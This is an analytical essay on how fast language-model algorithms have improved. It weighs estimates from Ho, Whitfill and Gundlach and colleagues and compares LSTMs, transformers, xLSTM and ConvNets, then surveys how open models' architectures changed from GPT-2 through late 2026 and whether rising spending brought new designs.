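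However, a fixed percentage can't represent an advantage that widens with scale. If the transformer's advantage did widen, the formula would probably attribute much of it to the passage of time. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over the years. These predicted held-out models about equally well, so the data couldn't show whether the exponents change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, had too few starting models across different levels of compute to analyse scale dependence.

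Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also raises a statistical objection to the whole approach. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality some are ahead, and developers decide how much to train after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes gains from better methods to the data, and so understates algorithmic progress. If good methods instead let developers use less data, the fit overstates it. In simulations with a true rate of 45 per cent a year, Whitfill got estimates of 16.5 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second.

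Nobody knows which case applies. Whitfill's one empirical hint is that controlled experiments give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Ho and colleagues divide by this exponent to calculate their rate of progress, so Whitfill suggests, as a first approximation, that they overstated the rate by a factor of nine.

A factor of nine is probably too large. The 0.37 describes how fast the loss falls towards a floor. Ho and colleagues left the floor out of their preferred version because their data couldn't determine it, and the total loss always falls proportionally more slowly than the part above the floor. Dividing the whole rate of progress by nine would also shrink the gain of 22,000 to about 3, which is less than later experiments measured directly on tiny models. Whitfill himself says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The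 objection to the method still stands, though, and one of the paper's authors calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

### Old and new designs side by side

As a remedy, Whitfill suggests running experiments, in which the researcher rather than the market decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small scale. Their final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, which date from 2017.

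They began with ablations, changing one part of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalising before each block rather than after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and using the optimiser AdamW instead of plain gradient descent reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The factors were 1.44 for rotary position embedding, 1.17 for SwiGLU and 1.09 for RMSNorm. The choice of step-size schedule hardly mattered.

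These gains don't multiply. When the team reverted four parts together to approximate the 2017 transformer, they found a gap of 1.33, although the separate results had led them to expect 3.55. They attribute this to old parts working worse inside a modern network than among the parts they were designed for. The 1.33 is somewhat uncertain, since it comes from fitted curves and individual training runs gave 2.7.

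The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. Including rough figures from the literature for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers raises the total gain to about 76-fold. The estimate of 22,000 is still nearly 300 times larger, so either it is badly wrong or something else adds to the gain at larger scale.

The team therefore trained families of transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. For each family, the team took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law. As compute grew, the loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer therefore changed the slope much more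 than six years of refinements to the transformer did.

As a result, the gap depends on how good the model needs to be. To get within 3.4 of the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to get within 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. By extending the lines, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain, approximately, at the compute levels of 2017. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level they use for 2023, all the innovations they consider together give a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. An earlier version of the paper gave higher totals, including one of more than 20,000 at the compute levels of about 2025, which other authors still quote.

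The 3,360 is a product of three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The second row measures the gain from better balancing model size and training text, not from a new architecture. In 2020 a scaling law from OpenAI led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected this. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 from the two published formulas and didn't test it in training runs.

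How the gain is divided between the first two rows is partly a matter of convention. The factor of 352 comes from comparing a transformer trained with the poor balance of 2020 with an LSTM trained with a good one. If both have the good balance, switching architecture alone accounts for a factor of about 1,300 out of the 3,360, or 88 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

### Why the gain grows

Two power laws with different exponents are enough to make the gain grow. Suppose the loss above the floor is $kC^{-a}$ for the old design and $mC^{-b}$ for the new one. If the old design uses compute $C$, the new one matches it with some smaller amount $C'$:

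$$kC^{-a} = mC'^{-b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C' = \left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{1/b} C^{a/b}$$

The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $C$ cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain rises with $C$ over the range where both laws hold.

With the paper's exponents, $a/b$ is 0.067/0.093, or about 0.72, so the gain grows as $C^{0.28}$. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. We can check this against the two thresholds above. To go from 3.4 to 2.5 above the floor, the LSTM needs $(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.067}$, or about 98 times as much compute, while the transformer needs $(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.093}$, or about 27 times as much. The gain should therefore grow by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6. Starting from 7.9, that gives about 28, close to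 the reported 29.

In this formula, $C$ is the compute of the old design. Measured by the new design's compute, $C'$, the gain grows faster, as $C'^{\,b/a-1}$, or roughly $C'^{\,0.39}$, which multiplies it by 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute. By 2023, the two measures give very different results. According to the published fits, a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using about 370 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 3,600 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The paper's total, without the allowance for mixture of experts, is about 1,700. Rounding in the exponents can explain the gap between 1,700 and 3,600, but not the gap between 1,700 and 370, so the headline figures seem to use the transformer's compute, which means they compare the models of 2023 with a hypothetical LSTM trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

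Growing gains also make it hard to say how fast algorithms improve, because the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same modern transformer with mixture of experts every year and increases only the compute, in line with the historical trend for notable models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, even though they had not changed. The gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at 2, so the rate of improvement by that measure would be zero.

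This could explain why Ho and colleagues found such fast and steady progress. Many of the older models in their data were recurrent, and compute grew throughout the period, so some of the apparent progress could come from a single invention whose benefit grew each year. Anyone with little compute would have seen much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms brought only about a 20-fold gain, compared with a 32-fold gain from ten years of hardware improvement at the pace of Moore's law.

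### How far the lines reach

The main weakness of the 3,360 figure is that the experiments used far less compute than it refers to. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the fits use only points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The LSTM's line therefore rests on about one order of magnitude of compute, and the comparison extends five orders beyond that. Even the 29-fold gap seems to be a slight extrapolation, since the fitted line puts an LSTM with 10¹⁷ FLOP at about 2.9 above the floor, not 2.5.

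Small errors in the slopes change the total greatly over such a wide span of compute. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the lines stayed fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. That range includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000, but its low end is 45 times lower. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but that figure relies on the lines staying straight and each family having been trained as well as possible.

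It is doubtful whether the LSTM was tested at its best. Gundlach and colleagues used a single LSTM layer and made it wider as the models grew. They also tested two layers, which did worse at every size and had a flatter slope. But extra depth may help only in larger models, and the best recurrent systems before the transformer were much deeper. Google's 2016 translation system had eight LSTM layers in its encoder and eight in its decoder.

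Another problem is that most of the parameters added to the larger LSTMs went into longer word vectors, and only a few into the recurrent layer, which carries information along the text. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and each needs a vector as long as the network is wide. In the largest LSTM, the table of these vectors takes up about 19.3 of the 20.5 million parameters, which leaves only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer has about 16 million parameters outside the table.

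The LSTM also learned from shorter stretches of text. During training, its error signal went back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from connections across 128. But even 128 tokens is very short by modern standards, and transformers tend to do better relative to recurrent networks on long texts. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the transformer's advantage.

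Gundlach and colleagues tuned the step size for each family with the same procedure. They admit that a more thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling, and that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers. In one of their checks, changing a single setting lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The higher loss came with the dropout settings that earlier work recommended, and the lower loss came without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

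Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models, by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol, that also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs. But they also cite several studies that found little difference in slope between architectures.

The gain at 2017 scale has better support. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that a transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translation model with 61 times less compute. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to Ho and colleagues. It appears to be this same figure, which Ho and colleagues quote alongside their own estimate of 7.2.) *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates a gain of 20 to 50 times from the results in the original transformer paper, although the upper figure uses the compute-heavy ConvS2S ensemble as its baseline. These estimates use different tasks and baselines, and all have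 weaknesses, but most are in the tens. The estimate of a gain in the thousands by 2023 depends almost entirely on two lines fitted to very small models.

A university group could easily afford to test the fitted lines at higher compute. The published fits predict that with 10²⁰ FLOP, an LSTM would end up about 1.8 above the floor and a modern transformer about 1.2. A run of that size takes about 70 hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of peak speed, though the LSTM would take longer and would need tuning first.

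### Mixture of experts, small components and data

If the gain from a new architecture can grow with compute, so can the gain from a component change. Mixture of experts is the most likely example. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it because it is hard to train at small scale, so they took a constant gain of 2 from the literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found much larger gains, which keep rising with compute. One found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

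The two papers disagree, since the larger gain was measured at a hundredth of the compute. Replacing the 2 with even the lower figure, 7, would raise the total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 11,800 and reduce the LSTM-to-transformer switch's share of it from 72 to 63 per cent. The transformer would remain the largest source of progress, but a change that does not alter attention would also have a gain that grows with compute.

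*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested smaller components directly. It trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model for 50,000 steps each, making one change at a time, and counted the steps each version took to reach the baseline's loss. It expected some changes to help at any scale and others, including multi-query attention, in which all heads share the same keys and values, to help only with a lot of compute. A figure below 1 means that the change increased the compute needed to reach the baseline's loss.

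| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Flash Attention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The authors take the last two rows as support for their theory, because changes that hurt the small model barely hurt the larger one. But all six figures moved towards 1, including those for layer normalisation and rotary embedding, which the theory says should help at every scale. The results fit equally well with the idea that all these changes matter less in a larger model, at least over 50,000 steps, which is far short of full training.

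The results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), so by the paper's own definition their gains should be at least 1. Because of this discrepancy, and because the experiment covered only two model sizes, it is weak evidence that either change becomes useful with scale. In any case, multi-query attention is valuable mainly because it makes a trained model cheaper to run.

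Better training data is a third possible source of progress, and Ho and colleagues couldn't separate it from better methods. An experiment from September 2026 tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each recipe included the optimiser and step sizes as well as the architecture. The experimenters then trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

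At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, and the better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Here too the gains don't multiply. Data and recipes together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

Both figures could be quite different in a frontier model, where the data gain may be smaller than 12.0 and the recipe gain larger than 3.7. The experimenters warn that careful filtering probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. They also think newer recipes helped mainly by making large training runs possible, keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP barely tests.

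The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't measure the gain from switching from the LSTM. Like the ablations, it showed that years of refinement to the transformer produced only a modest gain at small scale. It also suggests that data could account for much of the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because they considered the estimates too uncertain.

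### Rivals with equal compute

All these estimates compare the transformer with networks designed before it. A modernised rival might do much better, and in language the best test is xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM by a group in Linz that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors. The version tested uses a form of recurrence that the hardware can compute in parallel during training. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers with the same data and recipe. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the training runs used 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP.

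At equal training compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer over nearly the whole range. The largest runs used more than 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over the old LSTM is in the thousands. A recurrent network can therefore match a transformer at that scale, at least in loss.

The paper's explanation is that a recurrent layer takes fewer operations than attention on long texts (8,192 tokens in its experiments), so the same compute can train a larger model. When each model is the best size for its compute budget, models with the same number of parameters reach about the same loss regardless of architecture.

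This suggests that much of the gain over the old LSTM came from something other than attention. The xLSTM models alternate recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, as a transformer does with attention and feed-forward layers, and they benefit from the same modern training methods. The single-layer LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had no such stack. If someone had built a deep, parallel recurrent network in 2017, the transformer might have been only slightly better, or even worse. This is speculation, since no experiment has added these features to an LSTM one at a time and measured how the slope changes.

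There is good reason for caution about the xLSTM result, because the developers tested their own design and three of the five authors work for NXAI, the company behind it. They compared it with a plain Llama 2-style transformer, without a mixture of experts or any of the more efficient forms of attention. They measured loss and speed but not performance on tasks, and an average loss can hide a recurrent network's weakness at retrieving details. The "consistent power-law exponents" that the paper reports for xLSTM are consistent across models trained on different amounts of text per parameter. This doesn't mean that xLSTM and the transformer have the same slope.

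Something similar happened in image recognition, where transformers began to displace convolutional networks (ConvNets) after 2020. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence for many researchers' belief that transformers scaled better. Many papers had compared the new transformers with the original ResNet, a ConvNet from around 2015, and the strongest transformers had used far more compute than any ConvNet.

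A Google DeepMind team trained NFNet, a ConvNet published at about the same time as the first vision transformers, on about 4 billion labelled images without changing its architecture. Its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test, rose to 90.4 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent for the best NFNet trained without extra data. The largest run took about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. By the team's estimates, two vision transformers reached 90.2 and 90.3 per cent with 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours respectively on the same chips. NFNet was optimised for those chips and does less well on others, so the result doesn't show that ConvNets are more efficient in general. But the gap that people had attributed to architecture mostly disappeared when the ConvNet was trained with similar compute and data.

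*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) closed the gap differently, by updating the ConvNet's design. It combined many choices that researchers had previously examined only one at a time, and the resulting network competed well with the leading vision transformers on several benchmarks.

Neither result carries over directly to language, where the older rival was a recurrent network that couldn't train in parallel. The plain LSTM might well fall thousands of times behind at large scale, even after careful tuning. But in both fields a rival caught up once researchers gave it modern components or similar resources. A large gain over an old baseline therefore doesn't reliably show how much better the new architecture is than the best available alternative.

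## Have new architectures come faster as spending has risen?

Researchers proposed more alternatives to the transformer as spending rose, but none has clearly replaced it. Since 2023, developers of open models have also changed the transformer's parts more often. This is one field over nine years in which nearly everything else grew too, so it is hard to tell whether spending caused these changes.

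### Nine years of growing budgets

The transformer paper estimates that training its big model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-3 (May 2020) at 3 × 10²³, GPT-4 (March 2023) at 2 × 10²⁵ and Gemini Ultra (December 2023) at 5 × 10²⁵. For GPT-4.5 (February 2025), Epoch's estimates of chips and training days imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Training compute for a leading language model therefore grew at least five-million-fold in under eight years.

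The growth was fastest at the start. Between June 2017 and May 2024, the compute used for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year. But among the ten largest language models at each date, growth slowed around mid-2020 to a factor of about 5 a year (90 per cent interval 3.1 to 7.3). By then the largest language models used as much compute as the largest AI systems of other kinds, so they could no longer grow just by using a bigger share of the available hardware.

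Spending figures are less complete. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to nearly double between 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's seems to have risen about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. Neither company discloses how many of its researchers work on architecture, though that would be the most relevant input.

### About ninety ways around full attention

Gwern's bibliography is the best record of early proposals. Excluding entries on retrieval, it lists about 90 works: roughly 5 from 2018, 13 from 2019, 29 from 2020, 37 from 2021 and 8 from 2022. The count probably dropped in 2022 because Gwern stopped adding to the list, not because researchers lost interest. The bibliography is one person's reading list, and a few entries are analyses or image models rather than new designs for text, so only the general rise deserves much trust.

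The number of proposals grew about sevenfold from 2018 to 2021, or roughly twofold a year. If compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year, it would have grown about 860-fold over the same period. Proposals therefore rose with compute, but far more slowly. They may have risen simply because the transformer had become popular and more people were working on it.

Most of these designs were never widely used. Gwern cites a 2021 comparison in which transformer modifications often brought smaller gains than their inventors had reported. But the list also contains early versions of most of the techniques that the leading open models of 2026 use, including linear attention (2018 and 2020), sparse attention (2019), mixtures of local and global attention (2019 and 2020), state-space models (2021) and running the same layers several times (2018).

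No comparable list covers the years since 2022, but new designs kept appearing. Two academics, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, introduced Mamba in December 2023. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites Gated DeltaNet, gated slot attention, Hedgehog and several other forms of linear attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) introduces KronLSTM and compares it with four competing designs, all from 2025 or 2026.

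In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, the blogger Philipp Dubach counts more than 50 papers in 2025 on diffusion language models alone. These models start from noise or blanks and refine many tokens at once, instead of writing one token after another. This changes how a model generates text, but the network inside can still be a transformer, so the papers don't necessarily propose new architectures. Without a consistent count of new architectures each year, nobody can say whether researchers proposed them faster in 2025 than in 2021.

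### What leading open models changed

Adoption is easier to date because developers who release a model's weights have to reveal its architecture. The table lists the main changes in prominent models since GPT-2. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but it described the model's design. The rows from September 2026 onwards are based on Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of diagrams and specifications.

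| Date | Model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Starting point: layer normalisation, learned absolute positions, full attention |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Every second layer attends only to a local pattern of positions |
| February 2023 | Llama | RMSNorm, rotary position embedding, SwiGLU |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (70B) | Grouped-query attention |
| December 2023 | Mixtral | Mixture of experts |
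| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | Multi-head latent attention, many small experts |
| January 2025 | MiniMax-01 | Linear attention in seven layers out of eight |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next | Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four |
| Late 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sparse attention with a learned indexer |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Compressed keys and values, several residual streams |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Linear attention in 69 of 93 layers, no position signal, attention residuals |
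| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Layers share keys and values; most of a prompt skips the upper half of the network |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 60 of 70 layers see only the nearest 128 tokens |
| October 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 40 Mamba-2 layers, 8 attention layers |
| October 2026 | MiniMax's successor to M3 | Sparse attention in all 60 layers |
| October 2026 | Mistral's trillion-parameter model | Latent and sparse attention in all 72 layers |
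| November 2026 | GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | Sparse attention; 28 of 78 layers run twice |

The number of rows depends on what one includes, but the pace has clearly increased. Attention changed once in the nearly four years between GPT-2 and Llama. Since May 2024, one leading open model or another has changed how it stores or reads earlier text at least every eight months or so.

Some of this acceleration reflects when companies began to release strong models, which is partly why the changes cluster in 2023. Google's PaLM already had rotary embedding and SwiGLU in April 2022, ten months before Llama, and Google had trained very large mixtures of experts before Mixtral. The timing of releases can't explain the changes of 2025 and 2026, because by then many developers were releasing models regularly.

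Most of the recent changes reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, while many models of late 2026 accept about a million. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture of two methods. In one, the network compresses groups of neighbouring keys and values into single entries, and a learned indexer selects a few entries for each query to attend to. In the other, the network compresses keys and values much more heavily, but each query attends to all the compressed entries. At a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of the operations per output token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for keys and values.

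DeepSeek then simplified this design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) drops the heavily compressed kind of attention and lets several layers share one set of keys and values. It also splits the network into lower and upper halves, and computes the upper half's long-range keys and values from the lower half's output. Most prompt tokens can then skip the upper half, which nearly halves the work of reading the prompt. Lengthening the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the operations per output token by only a quarter.

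The memory savings are also large. A summary of Raschka's collection, also titled *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists 300 KiB per token for the keys and values of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which is nearly 2,000 times larger, needs 27 KiB. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes, partly because it stores each number in four bits. But sparse attention does not always save memory. When Moonshot converted K3's full-attention layers to sparse ones for K3.1 Pro, the figure rose from 27 to 33 KiB, because the model still keeps every earlier token and now also stores data for the indexer to search.

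A few changes have nothing to do with long texts. From GPT-2 onwards, each layer's output was simply added to its input, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$. DeepSeek-V4 carries several parallel streams instead of one:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ combines the streams into a single input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. An earlier version of this idea often became unstable in deep networks. DeepSeek therefore requires $B_l$ to have no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns to sum to one, so that repeated mixing can't amplify the signal. Kimi K3 changes the same connections so that a layer can select from the outputs of earlier layers. According to Raschka's notes, this improves results slightly but consistently, and adds about 4 per cent to the cost of training.

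Changes also spread quickly from one company to another. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* reports that Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's design within months, and that Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 in February 2026. Mistral's version followed in October.

Putting a published design into a product can still take a lot of work. Xiaomi's engineers write in *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) that sliding windows (layers that see only the nearest tokens) save much computation and memory in theory, but achieving those savings in production took "substantial engineering effort". They had to rework how their servers store, find and move cached text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary software for reusing cached prompts didn't suit the model's linear layers.

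### Thirty-two models from one autumn

Raschka's gallery has 32 models dated from late August to 23 November 2026. Sorted by how their layers read the text, they look like this:

| Type of attention | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 2 | A 33-billion-parameter coding model |
| Sliding windows, with full attention in some layers | 11 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Meta's Muse Spark Open |
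| Sparse or compressed attention, sometimes with sliding windows | 10 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.4 |
| Linear, state-space or convolutional layers, plus some attention | 9 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |

Few new open models still use full attention in every layer, as the original transformer did, but no other design has become the standard.

The designs of the 32 models were not all chosen independently. One is a fine-tuned Qwen model, another is a version of Kimi K3 trained to reason more briefly, and Tencent's Hy4 appears twice. Both MiMo models reuse the text networks of the previous generation. Four of the nine hybrids use Moonshot's form of linear attention, and two of these are K3 with further training. The gallery is also one expert's selection and includes some small research models, so the proportions don't measure what people use.

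The popularity of sliding windows is a bit surprising, because the idea is old and had a poor reputation. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) notes earlier findings that very small windows, or too few full-attention layers, can badly damage performance on long texts. Xiaomi borrowed a remedy from gpt-oss, an open model by OpenAI. Each attention head gets a learned number that the network adds to the denominator of the softmax. The attention weights can then sum to less than one, so a head can mostly ignore its window when nothing in it is useful. With this change, Xiaomi reports results equal to or better than those of full attention in every layer, though it says researchers don't fully understand why.

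MiniMax was one of the first companies to build a large hybrid, MiniMax-01, which used linear attention in seven out of eight layers. The company's M2, released in October 2025, went back to full attention in every layer. M2.5 did the same in February 2026, judging by a reader's comment on Raschka's survey of that month's models. By October 2026 MiniMax had left full attention again, this time for sparse attention.

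Z.ai also evidently hasn't settled on hybrids for all its models. Its GLM-5.3-Flash of August 2026 has 34 linear-attention layers out of 45, while the much larger GLM-5.4 of November has none. The two models belong to different product lines, so this isn't a reversal like MiniMax's. Hybrids have become more common since 2024, but it is too early to rule out a reversal of that trend.

### Has anything replaced the transformer?

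The strongest candidate to replace the transformer is Kimi K3. Three quarters of its layers are recurrent, if a recurrent layer is one whose memory does not grow with the text. Codepointer's newsletter article *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth of 580 models at its release, with a score of 57.1, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot itself concedes that K3 trails those two. Earlier alternatives to the transformer never got so close. Dubach cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that looked at the ten best models on each major benchmark and found that all of them were transformers.

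It is less clear whether K3 counts as a non-transformer. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists it as a mixture-of-experts transformer. DeepSeek uses the same label for V4.1-Flash, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes that model as having a "standard Transformer" backbone even though most of its layers attend to only 128 tokens.

The MiMo case also shows a weakness in the rule about memory. A sliding-window layer never stores more than its window, so its memory doesn't grow with the text either. If we called a model recurrent whenever most of its layers had a limited memory, about 22 of the 32 autumn models would qualify, including Meta's. This seems wrong, because a recurrent layer summarises all the earlier text, while a sliding-window layer applies ordinary attention within the window and discards the rest. The rule should require both a fixed-size memory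 and an update that carries old information forward. Under that rule, only the hybrids are partly recurrent.

All 32 also keep some layers that can attend to any earlier part of the text. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* notes that recent frontier models with linear attention are all hybrids of some kind, though some designs combine linear attention only with sliding windows, which keeps memory use constant regardless of text length. Purely recurrent language models exist, such as the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, but they are small and don't compete with the leading models.

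There is almost no evidence about the architectures of closed models, but there are also no reports that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has abandoned attention. OpenAI's and Google's open models, gpt-oss and Gemma 3, both mix sliding-window attention with full attention, which hints that the two companies are refining the transformer rather than leaving it. But a company might well keep its most valuable design secret and release something more conventional.

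As these models are usually described, there have therefore been no replacements since 2017. If K3 and similar hybrids count, there has been at most one partial replacement, and as of 2026 only some developers have adopted it.

### What a single history can show

Compute, proposals and adoptions all rose over the period, so they are bound to correlate with each other and with anything else that rose, such as the number of AI researchers, the quality of shared software and the length of the texts that customers want to process. A longer history of the field wouldn't separate the effect of spending from these other trends, because spending has hardly ever fallen. That would require comparing fields or companies that had different budgets in the same year.

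The delay between invention and adoption also makes it hard to tell what spending level produced a design, such as the linear attention in Qwen3-Next. Katharopoulos and colleagues published their version of linear attention in 2020, when the largest language model was GPT-3. If we date the design to 2020, much of the recent wave of adoption comes from ideas that researchers had when budgets were hundreds of times smaller. But Gated DeltaNet, the specific form that Qwen used, was less than a year old, and if we date the design from then, it was both invented and adopted in the years of heavy spending. Both dates are reasonable, and they support nearly opposite conclusions about whether spending brings new architectures.

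Comparing companies in the same year avoids some of this problem. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. Yet V3 changed the architecture more. It had latent attention, a mixture of many small experts and a new way of balancing the load among them, while Llama 3.1 405B was an ordinary transformer with grouped-query attention and no mixture of experts.

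The same seems to hold for DeepSeek's later models. V4-Pro, one of the most heavily modified open models, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a frontier model released three years earlier, in early 2023.

This is weak evidence that money discourages architectural change. A mixture of experts lowers training compute by design, so DeepSeek's low figure is partly a result of its architecture. There are also counterexamples. Nvidia, a wealthy company, builds hybrids, and K3 was both the largest open model at its release and one of the most unusual. The comparison does show that a developer can change its architecture without having the largest budget, at least if it can afford a run of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

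Replacements also haven't arrived in proportion to compute. Researchers moved from the LSTM to the transformer when a leading translation system took about 10²¹ FLOP or less to train. Language models have since used more than 100,000 times as much compute, but nothing has fully replaced the transformer. Still, nine years without a replacement can't rule out that higher spending has made one somewhat more likely.

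### Did the transformer bring the money?

The transformer came before the boom in spending on language models and took very little compute to develop, so the boom can't have caused it. The influence probably ran from architecture to spending, at least at first.

There are two good reasons to think the transformer helped raise spending. Parallel training let a company usefully spend money on thousands of chips, which would have been much harder with an LSTM. Each extra dollar of compute also probably improved a transformer more than it would have improved an LSTM. If the trends that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to tiny models held for larger ones, halving the loss above the floor would take about 1,700 times more compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM. Even a much smaller difference would have made large training runs more attractive.

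Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* (early 2025) disputes the view, common among commentators after DeepSeek's R1, that more efficient methods would reduce demand for chips. It argues that better methods raise the performance a company can expect from a very large training run, so the company has more reason to pay for one. It also argues that better methods make AI services cheaper, and that if those services can replace other things people pay for, such as human work, customers will buy enough to raise total spending.

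The essay doesn't claim that this always happens. It rejects the popular comparison with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its consumption, because efficiency usually reduces consumption in modern energy markets. Spending on computing infrastructure in general grew to about 1 per cent of American GDP by 2000 and then shrank relative to the economy, even though chips kept getting cheaper. AI spending could follow the same pattern if people eventually have as much AI as they want.

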